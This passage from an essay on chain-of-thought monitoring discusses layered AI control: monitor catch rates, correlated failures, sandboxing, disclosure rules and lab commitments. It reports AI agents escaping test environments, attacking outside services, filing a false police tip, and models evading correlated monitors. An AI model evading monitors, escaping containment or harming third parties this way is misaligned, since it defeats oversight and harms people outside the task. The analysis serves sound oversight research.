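Korbak and colleagues accept most of Mickens's premise. They write in their abstract that CoT monitoring, like every other known method of overseeing AI, misses some misbehaviour, and they recommend investing in it alongside the other methods. Mickens calls isolation a floor beneath linguistic monitoring, so he also leaves room for monitoring. They disagree about which layer oversight should rely on most.

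How much an unsound monitor helps depends on what happens after it catches something. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of an agent's escape attempts, and the agent keeps trying. If the system only blocks the attempts the monitor catches, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and Mickens's objection is decisive. If staff instead shut the agent down the first time the monitor catches it, the agent has to escape on its first attempt, and its chance of doing so is 5 per cent. According to OpenAI, a monitor would have worked in this second way before the Hugging Face break-in, by alerting people to early signs of trouble.

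It also matters whether the layers fail together. If a CoT monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts and an action monitor misses 40 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, the pair misses 4 per cent. If the actions look innocent in every attempt that the CoT monitor misses, the pair misses 10 per cent and the action monitor adds nothing. A capable model trying to evade detection would aim for attempts that both monitors miss. Taylor therefore suggests research into which kinds of monitoring are likely to fail at the same time. Even an imperfect limit on access helps here, because a bug in a sandbox is unrelated to whether the model wrote down its plan.

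So Mickens is right that nobody should rest a guarantee on what a model writes. But the July sandboxes failed too, and even a sound design must be built and configured correctly. For a system that could do catastrophic harm, access limits should come first, with monitors to detect attacks on those limits. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took a similar position in October. According to the Taiwanese opinion column *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀* (張恭銘, 2026), he called readable reasoning an important basis for governance but said the most trustworthy systems are those that stay safe even when people can't fully trust the model.

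### What developers tell outsiders

A customer or regulator usually can't run any of these checks and has to rely on what the developer discloses. According to Constantin, Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to build standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards. They also wanted developers to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

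A published score would help only if outsiders know which monitor produced it and which behaviour it covers. Common standards will take time to develop. The American standards agency NIST (2026) says that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after release are still at an early stage.

*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on, measure those properties (including how much a model can do in a single forward pass), and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". For example, a company that calls a model safe because the model can't plan sabotage without writing the plan down should state that assumption and say when it expects it to stop being true.

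Outsiders also need to know how much unwritten reasoning the architecture allows. In the dispute over Astra, OpenAI compared the model's depth only with GPT-4's, a figure it had never published. An upper bound on opaque serial depth would be more useful. A bound of, say, 20,000 steps would rule out a heavily looped design without revealing how many layers the network has. It wouldn't show how much of that depth the model uses, so the developer should also publish how capable the model is without chain-of-thought reasoning.

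In Europe, some reporting is already backed by law. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk". Companies that have signed up must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market, covering evaluations, safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

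The code refers to the chain of thought but does not require companies to use it for safety. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into a model's reasoning as one safety measure a company can use, along with filtering training data and releasing a model in stages. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also has signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their measures work. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning would therefore have trouble justifying saying nothing if that reasoning became harder to read.

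The Model Report must also include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the work. Five samples are enough to reveal a badly designed test, but if a model does something alarming in 1 per cent of runs, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the samples will include it.

None of this would necessarily have caught the July incident, which involved a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. California's SB 53 is more relevant there because it requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*.

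### Capability against scrutability

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They open with the year's incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

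The police tip is a good illustration of why a record of the reasoning matters. A log can establish that an agent sent it. Anyone deciding who should answer for it would also want to know whether the agent was following an instruction, took the police for part of the test, or knew that the tip was false and real. A developer that has designed away the evidence would be harder to hold responsible, which gives it the wrong incentive. (The text can still misreport the cause, so a court should be wary of treating it as a confession.)

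The first argument for moving reasoning out of readable text is that it saves money. 張恭銘 describes HybridAgent, an October 2026 system that moves an agent's internal reasoning into vectors and keeps text only for tool calls and messages. This reportedly makes the reasoning 2.7 to 3.7 times cheaper. If reasoning accounts for half the cost of a task, making it three times cheaper cuts the total cost by a third. Monitoring a model also costs money, and Constantin reports that OpenAI has put the compute cost of monitoring its own systems at 20 per cent. Customers notice a lower price immediately but may never notice that the reasoning has become harder to check.

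Competition makes this worse. A company that accepts the monitorability tax alone loses business to rivals that don't, and the rivals' models become no safer. Jakub Pachocki fears this dynamic, which he calls a "race into unmonitorability" in a quote in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Competitive pressure is a reason for a common rule, under which no company loses ground by complying. It justifies giving up on readable reasoning only if no such rule is possible.

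Mills raises the better objection that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor. If so, insisting on readable reasoning could mean keeping a worse-behaved model in use. But part of the evidence that newer models behave better comes from reading their reasoning, and that evidence gets weaker as the models become harder to monitor.

O'Keefe and Winter's principle is too strict if taken literally. Better text prediction alone seems to let models do more reasoning without writing it out, so a ban on any loss of scrutability would rule out most progress in pretraining. A more workable rule would let a developer use a less readable model for high-stakes work only after showing that other evidence, or tighter limits on access, left the developer at least as well protected as before.

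### What the laboratories have promised

As far as these reports show, no company has publicly accepted a rule like that. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (2026), Kahn reports that Pachocki committed OpenAI to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. OpenAI has also promised to publish CoT controllability scores for its leading models, and it has signed the entire EU code. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude against monitors that read its reasoning, although the company's errors exposed some of that reasoning to the reward.

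These are real commitments, but a company could keep them while oversight got worse. A chain of thought can stay legible while leaving out more of the model's reasoning over time, so a promise about legibility doesn't guarantee monitorability. Publishing a score doesn't oblige anyone to act on it either. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor but still released it. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's system card, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had been through its standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes.

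It is also unclear who would stop a deployment that went wrong. Help Net Security describes an analysis of the public record on how AI companies oversee the agents that write their own code. The analysis found a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but none that can withdraw it.
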